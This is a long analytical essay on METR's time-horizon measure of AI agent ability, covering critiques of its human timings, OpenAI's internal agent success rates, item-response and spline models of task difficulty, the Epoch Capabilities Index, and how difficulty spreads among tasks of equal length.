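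Witkin's last objection is that the testers, who earned $50 to $100 an hour, made more money by working slowly. But they also received bonuses. Anyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all testers spent on it, and the fastest person also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If a task averages two hours and a tester earns $75 an hour, an extra hour of work brings in about $75, while being the fastest brings in $150. Testers who expect to be the fastest therefore have good reason to hurry, but those with no chance can gain by slowing down. The scheme probably widens the differences between testers' times, though it isn't clear that it makes the times too long overall.

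In the comments on Transformer, the publication that ran the essay, Witkin went further and wrote that "the proper update is zero". He accepted that METR's results are decent evidence of improvement in software engineering, but said they were too noisy to show how much or how fast. When a reader brought up the study of other domains, he replied that those benchmarks share METR's problems, since many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. This is a fair objection to counting the benchmarks as independent confirmation.

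METR's measurements still seem to deserve some weight. Its measured horizon grew by a factor of about 3,300 between GPT-2 and o3, or nearly 12 doublings. If METR had overstated this growth by a factor of 18, the largest difference it found between the times taken by outside contractors and by people who knew the code, correcting for that would remove about four doublings and make the doubling time roughly one and a half times as long. Even after this large correction, growth on this type of task would still be rapid and exponential.

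### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

The work AI agents do for the researchers who build them is a more direct test of whether METR's horizons apply to real work. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) puts the 80% horizon for research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also estimates the models' 80% horizons on METR's tasks from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

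OpenAI's data come from tasks that researchers gave to agents in their ordinary work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to group these tasks by estimated human time and judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. According to a November update with the same title, the rate at which agents finished tasks on their own in October was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

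These two rates allow a rough check of Naam's 16 minutes. Treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of the two bands. The odds of success are 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, at the shorter length and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, at the longer one. Doubling the length thus multiplies the odds by about 0.63, which corresponds to a β of 0.66. With the same calculation for March, the results are:

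| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, because he adjusted his upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and this calculation does not. It also extrapolates a long way. If success on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and if it had been 38%, 7 minutes. Naam's figure is plausible but not precise enough to support a ratio of exactly 33.

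For Google, Naam relies on a chart that covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and stated that humans remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. This fits Naam's general picture, but it concerns the pace of research and doesn't confirm the nine-minute figure.

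The expected 80% horizon in Naam's comparison is also an estimate. His ratio implies that it is 33 times the 16-minute horizon, or almost nine hours. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because OpenAI's researchers often know their code well and METR's testers don't. tuesdaybornwhale points out in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* that AI models' results on METR's own code agreed with the published horizons only when METR used the times of outside contractors, not those of the maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, a factor of this size would reduce the gap from 33 to between two and seven. Naam acknowledges a factor of up to ten and argues that it isn't enough to explain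 the gap, which is right if the 33 is roughly correct.

Success rates also vary with the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories in the same data, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences could be due to length, since the figures combine short and long tasks. Even so, the differences are large enough that one horizon probably can't describe all of the work at even a single company.

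Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend depends on measuring the horizon at an 80% success rate. In the calculation above, the 80% horizon barely grew between March and October, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. Changes in what researchers delegate could distort both figures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, OpenAI cautioned that these changes may explain part of the improvement.

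The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more generally that benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. METR meant to solve this problem by using human time, which gives the scale real units. This works only if an hour on METR's tasks keeps a stable relation to an hour of other work. In its study of other domains, METR expected benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real tasks in the same field, and said it didn't know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

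## The view that difficulty should be estimated from AI results

METR's defenders and critics disagree about how well human time predicts a task's difficulty for AIs, and several statisticians prefer to estimate that difficulty from the AIs' own results. If 20 of 26 AIs solve one two-hour task and only two solve another, the results show that the second is harder for AIs, without anyone having to time a human. Human time is then one possible predictor of difficulty instead of its definition.

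### Ability and difficulty

An item-response model starts from a table with one row per AI and one column per task. Each cell holds the results of that AI's runs on that task. The table yields an estimate of every AI's ability and every task's difficulty, on the same scale. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − θ

where p is the chance that the AI solves the task, α is the AI's ability and θ is the task's difficulty. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. An AI whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and an AI one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time.

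Suppose that three tasks each take a human two hours, and that three AIs attempt all of them many times:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Middling AI | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Strong AI | 88% | 73% | 50% |

METR's curve can predict only one success rate per AI for all two-hour tasks. Fitted to these results alone, it would predict about 30%, 50% and 70% for the three AIs. The Rasch model reproduces all nine success rates, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for the three tasks and abilities of −1, 0 and 1 for the three AIs. Real results are noisier, so the software looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

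Jonas Moss, who reanalysed METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), points out that a student's percentage score on an exam depends on which questions were on the paper. An item-response model corrects for this by using other people's answers to estimate how hard each question is. It can also compare AIs that attempted different sets of tasks, as long as the sets overlap enough. *BRIDGE*, which compared how hard the tasks in METR's first suite are for AIs with how long they take humans, had results for only 51% of its combinations of AI and task. When the team randomly deleted half of those results, the new difficulty estimates still correlated at 0.97 with the original ones.

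The drawback is that the scale has no natural units. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. A reader can't tell from an ability of 1.3 what work the AI can do.

Tasks that no AI has solved cause another problem. AI results show only that these tasks are too hard for every AI tested so far, and an estimate based on those results alone would make them infinitely difficult. These tasks matter most for measuring the next generation of AIs. Human time is useful here because it gives a reason to expect one unsolved task to be harder than another.

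### Converting difficulty into human time

Timing people is slow and expensive, so the *BRIDGE* team tried to infer human times from AI results. Its model gives each task a second number, s, for how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s × (α − θ)

With s = 2, an AI one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 73% when s = 1. With s = 0, every AI has the same chance of success, so the task can't be used to measure ability. The team counted a task as solved if an AI passed at least half of its runs. This simplifies the calculation but treats an AI that passes half its runs the same as one that passes all of them.

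The team then fitted a straight line relating the difficulty of METR's tasks to the logarithm of their human times. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. To estimate the human time of a new task, the team adds AI results for it to the table, estimates its difficulty and reads the time off the line.

On Cybench, a set of security contests, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first human solvers took. But the R² was only 0.45, which suggests that most of these tasks took people similar lengths of time. If so, the method can be close on most tasks even if it isn't very good at telling longer tasks from shorter ones. The team also left out every task that no AI had solved.

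A second test used SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems for which annotators had estimated times. The inferred times increased with the annotators' time bands and matched them better than the guesses of two leading language models did. This support is weaker than it seems, because METR's contractors took far longer on short problems than the annotators estimated, so an accurate conversion to METR's scale should disagree with the annotators on those problems.

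*BRIDGE* found a trend close to METR's, with the horizon of the best AIs doubling about every six months. Its estimate of the leading horizon was lower, at roughly two hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which it ranked first, compared with METR's 4 hours 49 minutes.

Moss also assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty and log human time, with a random deviation for each task. When he plotted the estimated difficulties, he saw little curvature and thought the line fit decently, although the tasks were more spread out around it than he would have liked. He estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months on TH1.1. Whether the line is straight matters when converting ability into minutes, and it is the main question Nguyen and Fithian set out to answer.

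### Letting the line bend

Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. As a standard of comparison they used a slightly altered version of METR's own curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance that an AI passes a task of length t, and log₂ t is that length in doublings. Each AI has its own α, but all of them share one slope β. METR's published method gives every AI its own slope, so it estimates 52 numbers for 26 AIs, while this version estimates 27. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had already found that the shared slope predicts new results better. Nguyen and Fithian found the same, so they tested their own models against METR's shared-slope version.

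The horizon h is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero, so log₂ h = α / β. In this model, an AI's log horizon is its ability expressed in different units.

Model 1 replaces the straight line with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts task length into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline, a curve made of smooth pieces joined end to end. The curve can be steep in one place and almost flat in another, but it never falls as length increases, so longer tasks can't be easier on average in their model. To fix the scale, they required f to leave the shortest and longest task lengths unchanged.

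All AIs share the same f. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each AI, but this did not improve on the straight line. One AI's results are too few to reveal a bend reliably, but the combined results of 26 AIs that find the same tasks easy or hard can reveal it.

Model 1 still gives tasks of equal length the same difficulty. Model 2 drops this assumption and gives every task its own difficulty θ:

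log(q / (1 − q)) = α − β × θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + ξ + ε

In these equations:

- q is the chance of success that follows from the AI's ability and the task's difficulty.
- f(log₂ t) is the average difficulty of tasks of length t.
- ξ is the family effect, which makes all the tasks in a family harder or easier than their lengths suggest. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.
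- ε is the task effect, which applies to one task only. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The standard deviation τ can change with the average length of the family's tasks, and σ can change with the length of the task itself. The family effect also serves the same purpose as METR's square-root weights. If an AI solves ten near-identical crosswords, Model 2 attributes much of its success to an easy family, so the ten successes don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

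One more step allows for the fact that repeated runs of an AI on the same task tend to end the same way. Some AIs have a particular strength or blind spot that neither α nor θ can describe. For each pair of AI and task, Model 2 therefore draws the actual chance of success p from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1:

p ~ Beta(q × φ, (1 − q) × φ), with φ = (1 − ρ) / ρ

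The average of p is q, and ρ is the correlation between runs. If ρ is near 0, p stays close to q. If ρ is near 1, p is almost always close to 0 or 1, so a sixth run adds very little to the first five.

A horizon describes tasks of a given length in general, so Nguyen and Fithian average the success rate over the difficulties that a new task of that length might have:

p(t) = the average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β × θ))), where θ ~ Normal(f(log₂ t), σ² + τ²)

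The second term in the normal distribution is its variance, the sum of the variance between families and the variance within them. This variance does not affect the 50% horizon, because tasks that are harder than average lower the success rate there by as much as equally unusual easy tasks raise it. The 50% horizon is therefore the length h at which f(log₂ h) = α / β.

Model 2 has no closed-form solution, so the software alternates between estimating abilities and difficulties from the current f and refitting f to those estimates. A task's final difficulty combines the results of every AI that attempted it with a prediction from its length and family. The AI results dominate when many of them are informative, but when nearly every AI fails a task, the estimate stays closer to the prediction from its length. Even in this model, therefore, human time has a large influence on the estimates for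 the hardest tasks.

### Testing on unseen families

A model with more parameters will nearly always fit the data it was fitted to better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on results they had held back. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every group. Keeping each family in one group matters because a model could otherwise estimate the difficulty of a four-by-four crossword from results on the three-by-three version.

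They scored the predictions in four ways, with lower scores being better:

- The log score is −log of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If it predicted an 80% chance of success, a pass costs 0.22 and a fail costs 1.61.
- The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the result. The same prediction costs 0.04 for a pass and 0.64 for a fail.
- Two further scores judge the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, a fail on a task shorter than the horizon costs 0.8 and a pass on a longer one costs 0.2. The two expected costs are equal where the true success rate is 80%, so a horizon placed at any other length does worse on average.

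They calculated each of the four scores with three sets of weights, which gave 12 metrics. The first set weights all tasks equally, the second weights all families equally, and the third is METR's compromise between the two.

Model 1 and Model 2 both had better point estimates than the shared-slope curve on all 12 metrics. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because every metric uses the same runs and several measure nearly the same thing. Nguyen and Fithian also don't claim that each of the 12 differences is statistically significant. For single AIs, most of the intervals for Model 2's improvement included zero. The case for the new models therefore depends on pooling the results of many AIs.

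Much of the improvement comes from six AIs from around the time of GPT-4, which METR's chart places between 2 and 15 minutes. For these AIs, the straight line is above the observed success rates at some task lengths and below them at others. Some of their new 50% horizons are outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. METR had considered a shift of that size relatively unlikely when it discussed giving each task its own difficulty.

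All three curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so Model 1 and Model 2 add little if the aim is only to know a recent AI's horizon. They help more in comparing recent AIs with those of 2023 and 2024, because the straight line misplaces the older ones.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The six AIs changed because their horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat. Outside that range, f is close to a straight line.

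A made-up example shows why this matters for horizons. Suppose that each doubling of length adds one unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and 0.2 units inside it. Going from 3 to 30 minutes takes about 3.3 doublings, and so does going from 30 minutes to 5 hours:

| Change in horizon | Doublings | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 3.3 | 0.7 units |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 units |

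The two increases cover the same distance on METR's chart, but the second needs five times as much improvement. The flat stretch also magnifies errors. Overestimating an AI's ability by 0.2 units doubles its estimated horizon inside the flat stretch and lengthens it by about 15% outside.

Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two ways this can make horizons misleading. One is poor predictiveness, where a task's length is a weak guide to whether an AI will solve it. An AI with a 15-minute horizon may then have almost the same success rates as one with a 4-minute horizon. In Model 2, success rates differ much less between those two AIs than between other AIs whose horizons are equally far apart, whether the task takes 15 seconds or 16 hours.

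The other is poor comparability. Even if length predicts difficulty reasonably well overall, the same multiple can represent different amounts of progress in different parts of the range. A single correlation over the whole range, such as the one in *BRIDGE*, can't show this.

Moss saw little curvature in much the same data, but he judged this from a plot of a model that assumed a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the curve's shape from the data and tested it on unseen task families, so their evidence is stronger, but it applies only to METR's tasks. Length may generally be a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, or METR may have happened to include some hard short tasks and easy longer ones.

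The line relating difficulty to task length could bend in other places in new task suites. METR's tasks extend to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight line should continue beyond that. If difficulty levels off again for tasks of several days, time horizons in that range could grow very quickly without much improvement in the AIs. If difficulty instead rises more steeply with length, real progress could look like stagnation.

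### Why METR's horizons still measure ability

To test whether the bend in the conversion distorted METR's whole chart, Nguyen and Fithian put Model 2's abilities on METR's scale without using the bent curve. They chose two constants, u and v, so that 2^(u + v × α) minutes came as close as possible to METR's published horizons. The resulting horizons matched METR's almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly better than Model 2's own horizons did.

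The two kinds of model convert ability into a horizon differently. With a straight line, the log horizon is α / β, so plotting horizons on a logarithmic scale amounts to plotting abilities. Model 2 must also invert f to get back to minutes, which stretches the distances between AIs where f is flat. Replacing f with a straight line barely changes the abilities themselves, because they depend on results for tasks of all lengths and f is bent in only part of that range.

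Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may be measuring ability, although it means to measure human time. This is reassuring for most uses of the chart, because the steady rise since 2019 is also a steady rise in estimated ability, and nothing in Model 2 suggests that the rise came from forcing a straight line onto the data. But if f is bent, the label "10 minutes" is wrong for an AI in the flat stretch, though the AI's position relative to the others is about right.

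The high R² doesn't independently confirm METR's results. Both calculations use the same runs on the same tasks, so any bias in the choice of tasks affects both. The match also wasn't guaranteed, because the published horizons would have differed more from the abilities with a longer flat stretch or a sharper bend.

The analysis assumes that a single number can describe each AI's ability. If one AI is good at security and another at machine learning, no single ranking of the tasks by difficulty suits both. Model 2 treats such mismatches as random correlation between runs, which makes its estimates more conservative but doesn't identify the cause. Nguyen and Fithian list this assumption among the conditions for a valid horizon, along with representative tasks and accurate, meaningful human times, and assume that all of them hold.

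### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Someone who accepts that METR's chart mostly shows ability might leave out human time altogether. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The central equation has the same form as the others:

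expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

C is the AI's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s is the benchmark's slope. An AI whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145, but different slopes. WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21:

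| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates AIs of similar ability well, but AIs far above or below its difficulty all score near 100% or near zero. WeirdML separates AIs less sharply but over a wider range. The index combines many such benchmarks, so it can compare AIs from different years that have no informative benchmark in common.

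Epoch AI fits all the numbers together and publishes a 90% credible interval for each AI. Given the statistical model and its starting assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the AI's true capability is in that range. Epoch AI includes an AI only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because more extreme scores carry little information about ability.

Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An AI that scores 170 is therefore as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These two scores have no uncertainty in the index because all other AIs are measured against them. Epoch AI compares the scale to Elo ratings in chess, which are equally arbitrary and have no maximum.

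A ten-point ECI gain multiplies the odds of success by a definite factor on each benchmark, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8 on ARC-AGI. But an employer can't tell from it whether an AI could take over a two-hour task. That requires linking ECI scores to human time again, as Naam did when he used them to estimate horizons on METR's tasks, and any bend in the relationship between human time and difficulty then affects the estimate again.

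Another limitation of the index is that it assigns one difficulty to a whole benchmark, which averages out differences between the tasks within it. *BRIDGE* and Nguyen and Fithian estimate a difficulty for each task, which lets them examine how far tasks of equal length differ. They need results for each task to do this, whereas Epoch AI needs only overall scores. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that many major benchmarks for AI agents don't publish task-by-task results.

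Choosing a different mix of benchmarks can change the ranking. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while *BRIDGE* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first and attributes the difference to the benchmarks each used. A specialised AI can also get a low ECI score despite being very good in its own field, and Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also includes a capability index alongside time horizons.

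*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that neither ECI points nor hours of time horizon are equal steps of capability. If hours were, the rise from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. It also warns against treating agreement between the two measures as confirmation. People design benchmarks around what current AIs can and can't do, so the 2024 acceleration in both measures could come from a shared flaw in measurement.

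The case for leaving out human time is strongest where human time predicts difficulty poorly. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for AI agents, but so were 44.4% of those that were easy for people. The agents often struggled to see and operate the screen, which takes people little time. An item-response model can still rank these tasks by how often agents fail them. Converting the ranking into hours would give it units that most readers understand, but the hours would poorly predict which tasks an agent can do.

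## How widely tasks of one length differ, and whether the spread grows

METR's data clearly show that tasks of the same length differ widely in how hard they are for AIs. It is much harder to tell whether difficulty varies more among long tasks than among short ones. This matters most for the newest models, because their horizons depend on the longest tasks. If difficulty varies more among those tasks, the horizon estimates depend more on which of them METR happened to include.

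### Evidence from repeated runs

The simplest way to see the spread is to run one AI several times on each task. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the success curve gives it roughly a 50% chance on tasks of this length. If it had that chance on every task, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of the tasks, rather than the roughly two thirds observed.

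These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the task matters. Suppose that GPT-5's success rate was 100% on a third of the tasks, 0% on a third and 50% on the rest. The variance of these rates is

1/3 × 0.5² + 1/3 × 0.5² + 1/3 × 0² ≈ 0.17

When runs are scored 1 or 0 and average one half, their variance is 0.25. So about two thirds of the variation in GPT-5's results came from differences between tasks, and about a third from chance differences between runs of the same task.

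The estimate is rough because there were few tasks and because an AI that passes six runs in a row may not always succeed. An AI with a 90% chance of solving a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time. METR measured the horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with TH1. *How to game the METR plot* reports that TH1 had 14 tasks of one to four hours, so each third probably contains at most five tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian made a similar comparison with all 26 AIs and 228 tasks in their data. They used the version of METR's curve in which all AIs share one slope, and assumed that its predictions were right for every task and that runs were independent. On those assumptions, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

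The expected share of unanimous sets is already high because many pairings of AI and task are one-sided. A strong AI will nearly always pass a ten-second question, and a weak one will nearly always fail an eight-hour research problem. The difference between expected and observed results is clearer in the mixed sets, which should have made up 40% of the total but made up only 17%. A spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length would have this effect. If an AI has a 95% chance of passing one two-hour task and a 5% chance of passing another, its average is 50%, but six runs on either task will all have the same result about 74% of the time.

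Unanimous results can also have another cause. An AI may have a strength or blind spot that other AIs don't share, in which case the task isn't unusually easy or hard in general. METR's small experiment with repairs to its own code contains examples of both. Three of the repairs each took a maintainer five minutes, and contractors took between 69 and 93 minutes, in one case on a slightly different version. METR's staff scored the AIs' solutions between 0 and 1, as if reviewing a colleague's code:

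| Repair | Contractor's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that fails because a folder is missing | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Complete one half of a two-part request | 69 minutes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the comments was easy for the maintainer but hard for all three AIs. Of the other two repairs, GPT-4o did better on the missing folder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the two-part request, so no single ranking by difficulty fits both models. The 83% includes both the differences shared by all the AIs and those that depend on the AI. It also combines tasks of all lengths, so it can't show whether the spread grows with length.

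*BRIDGE* makes it possible to express the spread in human time. Its R² of 0.81 leaves 19% of the variance in difficulty for differences between tasks of equal length and for errors. With a straight line and this R², a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task that is longer by

√(0.19 / 0.81) ≈ 0.48

standard deviations of log task length. About two fifths of the tasks in TH1 take seconds and most of the others take minutes to hours, so one standard deviation of log length is probably four or five doublings. The harder task is then as hard as an average task about four to five times as long.

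With this spread, two-hour tasks within one standard deviation of their average difficulty range from as hard as an average half-hour task, or slightly easier, to as hard as an average task of 8 to 11 hours. If difficulty follows a normal distribution, about a third of two-hour tasks fall outside this range. Errors in the human times and estimated difficulties account for some of the variation, so the true spread is somewhat narrower. The calculation also assumes that the spread is the same at every length.

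### Why raw success rates can't show growth

Comparing how much one AI's success rates vary among short tasks and among long ones is a misleading way to test whether the spread grows, because success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. If their average is p, their variance can be at most p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when the average is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 99%. This limit is therefore highest for tasks near the AI's own horizon, where the average is about 50%. It peaks near 15 minutes for an AI with a 15-minute horizon and near four hours for one with a four-hour horizon, even if both attempt the same tasks.

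On four of METR's eight-hour research problems, Claude Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. An AI that failed every run would have a standard deviation of zero. Because the problems were the same, the differences in standard deviation come from the AIs.

Log-odds, the scale that item-response models use, avoid this limit. Suppose two tasks are two units apart on that scale. An AI whose ability is midway between them solves the easier one 73% of the time and the harder one 27%. An AI four units stronger solves them 99% and 95% of the time. The gap in success rates shrinks from 46 percentage points to 4, but the tasks are still two units apart.

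To estimate that distance well, an analyst needs results from many AIs. Each AI's results are most useful for tasks near its ability, where it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For example, GPT-4's results help rank tasks that take a few minutes, and Opus 4.6's help rank tasks that take many hours. An item-response model combines these results into one scale, so the analyst can compare the spread at different lengths.

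### Why the spread might shrink

Longer tasks usually have more steps, and an unusually hard step matters less when there are many others. The chance of passing every step is the product of the separate chances, so their logarithms add up. If d is minus the logarithm of an AI's chance of passing a step, a task's total difficulty on this scale is

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how large the spread is relative to the average. Write c for the coefficient of variation of a single step, and r for the correlation between the difficulties of any two steps in the same task. For a task of n steps, the coefficient of variation is

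c × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

With c = 1, the results are:

| Steps in the task | Independent steps (r = 0) | Correlated steps (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.51 |

If the steps are independent, the relative spread keeps falling as a task gets more steps. With a correlation of 0.25 between steps, it levels off at 0.5, the square root of the correlation, and most of the fall has happened by 16 steps. Some correlation is likely because the steps of a task share a topic, tools and often a codebase. An AI that doesn't understand a project's code will have trouble with many of the steps, so adding more steps from the same project won't average that weakness away.

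The correlation between steps has a large effect on success rates. Suppose an AI solves a 64-step task of average difficulty half the time. If the steps are independent, it solves a task one standard deviation easier 55% of the time and a task one standard deviation harder 46% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the rates are 71% and 35%.

METR has some related evidence about people. When it modelled how much completion times differ between people who had completed the same task, it found no clear change with task length. If a person's speed varied independently from step to step, the variations would average out, and people's times on 16-hour tasks would differ, in relative terms, only an eighth as much as their times on 15-minute tasks. So a person who starts slowly probably tends to stay slow, which limits the averaging. But METR has few repeated successful attempts at long tasks,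 and human speed is not the same as difficulty for AIs.

### Why the spread might grow

Small differences in reliability can add up over a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. One possible reason is that a task consists of many steps and failing any of them ruins the attempt. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

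Ord notes that some tasks may be easier than others per unit of time. Suppose that an AI passes each step of one kind of task 99% of the time and each step of another kind 97% of the time:

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 17 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 53% | 14% | 38 | 6.7 |
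| 128 | 28% | 2% | 26 | 18 |

As tasks get longer, the gap in success rates widens at first, then narrows as both rates approach zero. The ratio of the odds, which corresponds to distance on an item-response scale, keeps growing. The gap measured in task length stays the same. Passing three steps at 99% each is about as likely as passing one step at 97%, so a task of the harder kind always has about the same success rate as a task of the easier kind that is three times as long.

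Whether the spread grows therefore depends on the scale. In this example, it grows when measured in odds and stays constant when measured in equivalent length. The averaging example has the same ambiguity. If the steps are independent, the total difficulty of a 64-step task has a standard deviation eight times that of a single step and a mean 64 times as large, so the spread grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the mean.

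How much the odds ratio grows also depends on how good the AI is. If a newer AI passes each step 99.9% of the time on the easier kind of task and 99.7% on the harder kind, its success rates after 64 steps are 94% and 83%. The odds ratio is then 3.2, compared with 6.7 for the older AI. An item-response model that gives each task a fixed difficulty can't represent this exactly, because the odds ratio between the same two tasks is larger for the weaker AI than for the stronger one.

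Ord's evidence for a constant failure rate is suggestive. He fitted a constant-rate model to METR's charts for six AIs and judged that it matched about as well as METR's curve, despite having one adjustable parameter instead of two. He did not formally test which fits better, and he says it is unknown whether the pattern holds for other task suites. The risk of failure would also compound less for an AI that can notice and repair its mistakes.

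The shape of the success curve gives a further hint, since mixing tasks with different failure rates slows the decline in average success. For an equal mix of the two kinds in the table, average success is 33% after 64 steps. If the failure rate were constant, success after 128 steps would be 33% squared, or 11%, but the mix gives 15% because most of the remaining successes are on the easier kind. Human success also declined more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. People succeeded about 50% of the time on METR's tasks at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate predicts about 6%. A spread among tasks could explain this, but so could differences between the people or an ability to recover from errors.

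### What Model 2 shows about the spread

The most direct evidence comes from Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2, in which the spread between families (τ) and the spread within them (σ) are both smooth functions of task length. Each can rise, fall, or do both as length increases, so the model allows longer tasks to vary more but doesn't require it.

On a chart of difficulty against human time, Nguyen and Fithian draw a band that extends one s above and one s below the average difficulty, where

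s = √(σ² + τ²)

If the model is right, about 68% of new tasks from new families should fall inside the band. But the paper doesn't give values for s at different lengths or test whether s changes with length. The band describes the fitted model, which is much weaker evidence than a test with a margin of error.

They use the chart mainly to check whether length is a good guide to difficulty. For this they compare the average difficulty curve with a reference line, measuring difficulty and log length in standard deviations. A straight line with slope b accounts for b² of the variance in difficulty and leaves 1 − b² unexplained. The two parts are equal when

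b² = 1/2, or b ≈ 0.71

Where the curve is at least as steep as this line, length explains about as much variation as it leaves unexplained, or more. By this test, length is a good guide across the whole suite but a poor one from 2 to 30 minutes, where the curve is flat. Length can be a poor guide there even if the tasks vary no more in difficulty than elsewhere.

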